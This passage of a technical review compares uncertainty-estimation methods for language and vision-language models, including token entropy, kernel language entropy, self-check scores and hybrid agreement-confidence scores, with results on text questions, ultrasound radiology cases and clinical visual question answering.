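Kernel language entropy uses the same samples as semantic entropy, but links answers by how strongly they entail each other instead of sorting them into separate groups. It had the highest AUROC for both short and long answers, but for short answers token entropy was almost as good and took less than a fifth of the computation.

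Seifi and colleagues asked the same 218 questions twice, once for a brief answer and once for a detailed one, to separate the effect of length from that of the questions. Accuracy barely changed (55.4% and 54.6%). With the longer answers, the AUROC of token entropy at temperature 1 fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while that of the self-check rose from 0.63 to 0.73. A single token is weak evidence of whether a whole paragraph is right, but the model has more to judge in a full answer than in one word.

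Short answers also cause problems when agreement between samples is used to measure uncertainty. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, ten samples formed only 1.4 groups on average, so semantic entropy was zero for many questions. On MM-Vet, which has brief free-text answers, the average was 5.6 groups.

Token entropy did badly at temperature 0.1 partly because Seifi and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities that remained after the temperature adjustment and a nucleus threshold of 0.9. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, the first has a probability of 0.9998 at temperature 0.1, so the threshold removes the second and the entropy is zero. With two possible tokens, the entropy is zero whenever the leading token has a probability above about 0.555 at temperature 1. For a one-token answer, a user with the original logits can calculate the entropy at temperature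 1 without the second pass. Longer answers need the second pass because a different early token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it.

The self-check's average AUROC rose with model size, from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for the largest ones, while kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, the self-check scored 0.76 and kernel language entropy scored 0.72. Similarly, for text, a single statement of confidence sometimes did better than agreement among sampled answers when the models were stronger.

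Seifi and colleagues also combined methods that need little compute. Their program uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and the self-check for longer ones. It also reruns the question with "unknown" allowed as an answer, and marks the original answer as doubtful if the model then answers "unknown". The program's average AUROC was 0.79 with three passes, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy with eleven. This advantage may be slightly overstated because the questions used to calibrate the program were also in the test set. For the smallest dataset, which had 60 questions, the calibration and test sets were identical.

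Even good rankings excluded many usable answers. If a model has accuracy $a$ and the user accepts an error rate of $r$, a perfect ranking lets it answer a share $a/(1-r)$ of the questions. For short answers, average accuracy was 62%, so the limit with 20% errors was 0.62/0.8, or 78% of questions. The best single method reached 51%. For long answers, the limit was 70% and the best method reached 36%.

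### Medical images

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested repeated answers on four commercial models. They collected 20 answers from each model at temperature 1 for each of 94 multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each answer came with a stated confidence from 0 to 100%.

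The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote and the AUROC of agreement, stated confidence and a hybrid score. An answer's hybrid score is the share of runs that give that answer multiplied by the average confidence in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80, or 48. The option with the highest hybrid score becomes the answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence, first run | Agreement, 20 runs | Hybrid, 20 runs |
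|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The hybrid did better than agreement for all four models, as similar combinations did on text. Han and colleagues recommend it partly because it was the only score with a statistically significant result for every model. This is weak evidence that the hybrid is better than the other scores. For GPT-4o, its 95% interval was 0.509 to 0.749, while the interval for the first stated confidence was 0.491 to 0.703. Only the hybrid's interval excludes 0.5, but the two mostly overlap.

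With only 94 cases, most of the differences in the table could be noise. The clearest difference is for Gemini 3 Pro, whose first stated confidence was barely better than guessing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one statement of confidence did at least as well as 20 runs. Voting had little effect on accuracy, except for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 48.9% on the first run to 55.3% with ten runs.

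Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, used a larger set of 1,680 questions about eight kinds of medical image, such as MRI scans and microscope slides. They tested eight uncertainty methods on twelve models, with ten answers per question for each of up to four orderings of the options. Accuracy was only 34% to 47%. The probability of the option letter was among the best methods for ranking answers in eleven of the twelve models. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, this probability had an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.657 for agreement.

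The uncertainty methods generally worked worst on the types of images where the models were least accurate, which is where a doctor would most need a warning that an answer might be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of the MRI questions correctly, and its uncertainty scores were most useful there. It answered only about a third of the questions about endoscopy and tissue slides correctly, and no method had an AUROC above about 0.6 on those questions.

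Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer. Accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 points. The table shows five of the models, and its last column shows how much the agreement score's calibration error changed.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | +34.3 points |
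| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | +32.8 points |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 13.0% | +26.1 points |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +11.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.5 points |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. In the first four rows, the error rose by about as much as accuracy fell, so confidence hardly changed. The models' answers agreed with each other about as much as before, but now on a wrong option.

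Qwen2.5-VL-72B is an important exception. Its accuracy fell by 15.6 points, but the calibration error of its agreement rose by only 2.5, so agreement must have fallen by roughly 13 points. The calibration error of its letter probability rose by 12.1 points, so for this model agreement tracked the drop in accuracy much better than letter probability did.

Molmo-7B's 1.6% is far below what random choice among a few options would give, so the model must have almost never chosen the new option. Some of the failure may come from a bias against rejecting all the listed diagnoses rather than from misreading the image. A multiple-choice format also prevents the model from naming a diagnosis that isn't on the list. Sampling free-text answers would remove that restriction, but someone would then have to decide which answers match.

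Uncertainty on the original question partly predicted which correct answers would change. When Fazla and colleagues added the "none" option but kept the correct one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's original agreement score predicted which correct answers would become wrong with an AUROC of 0.771, and the letter probability did so with an AUROC of 0.798. When "none" replaced the correct option, the AUROCs were only 0.593 and 0.648.
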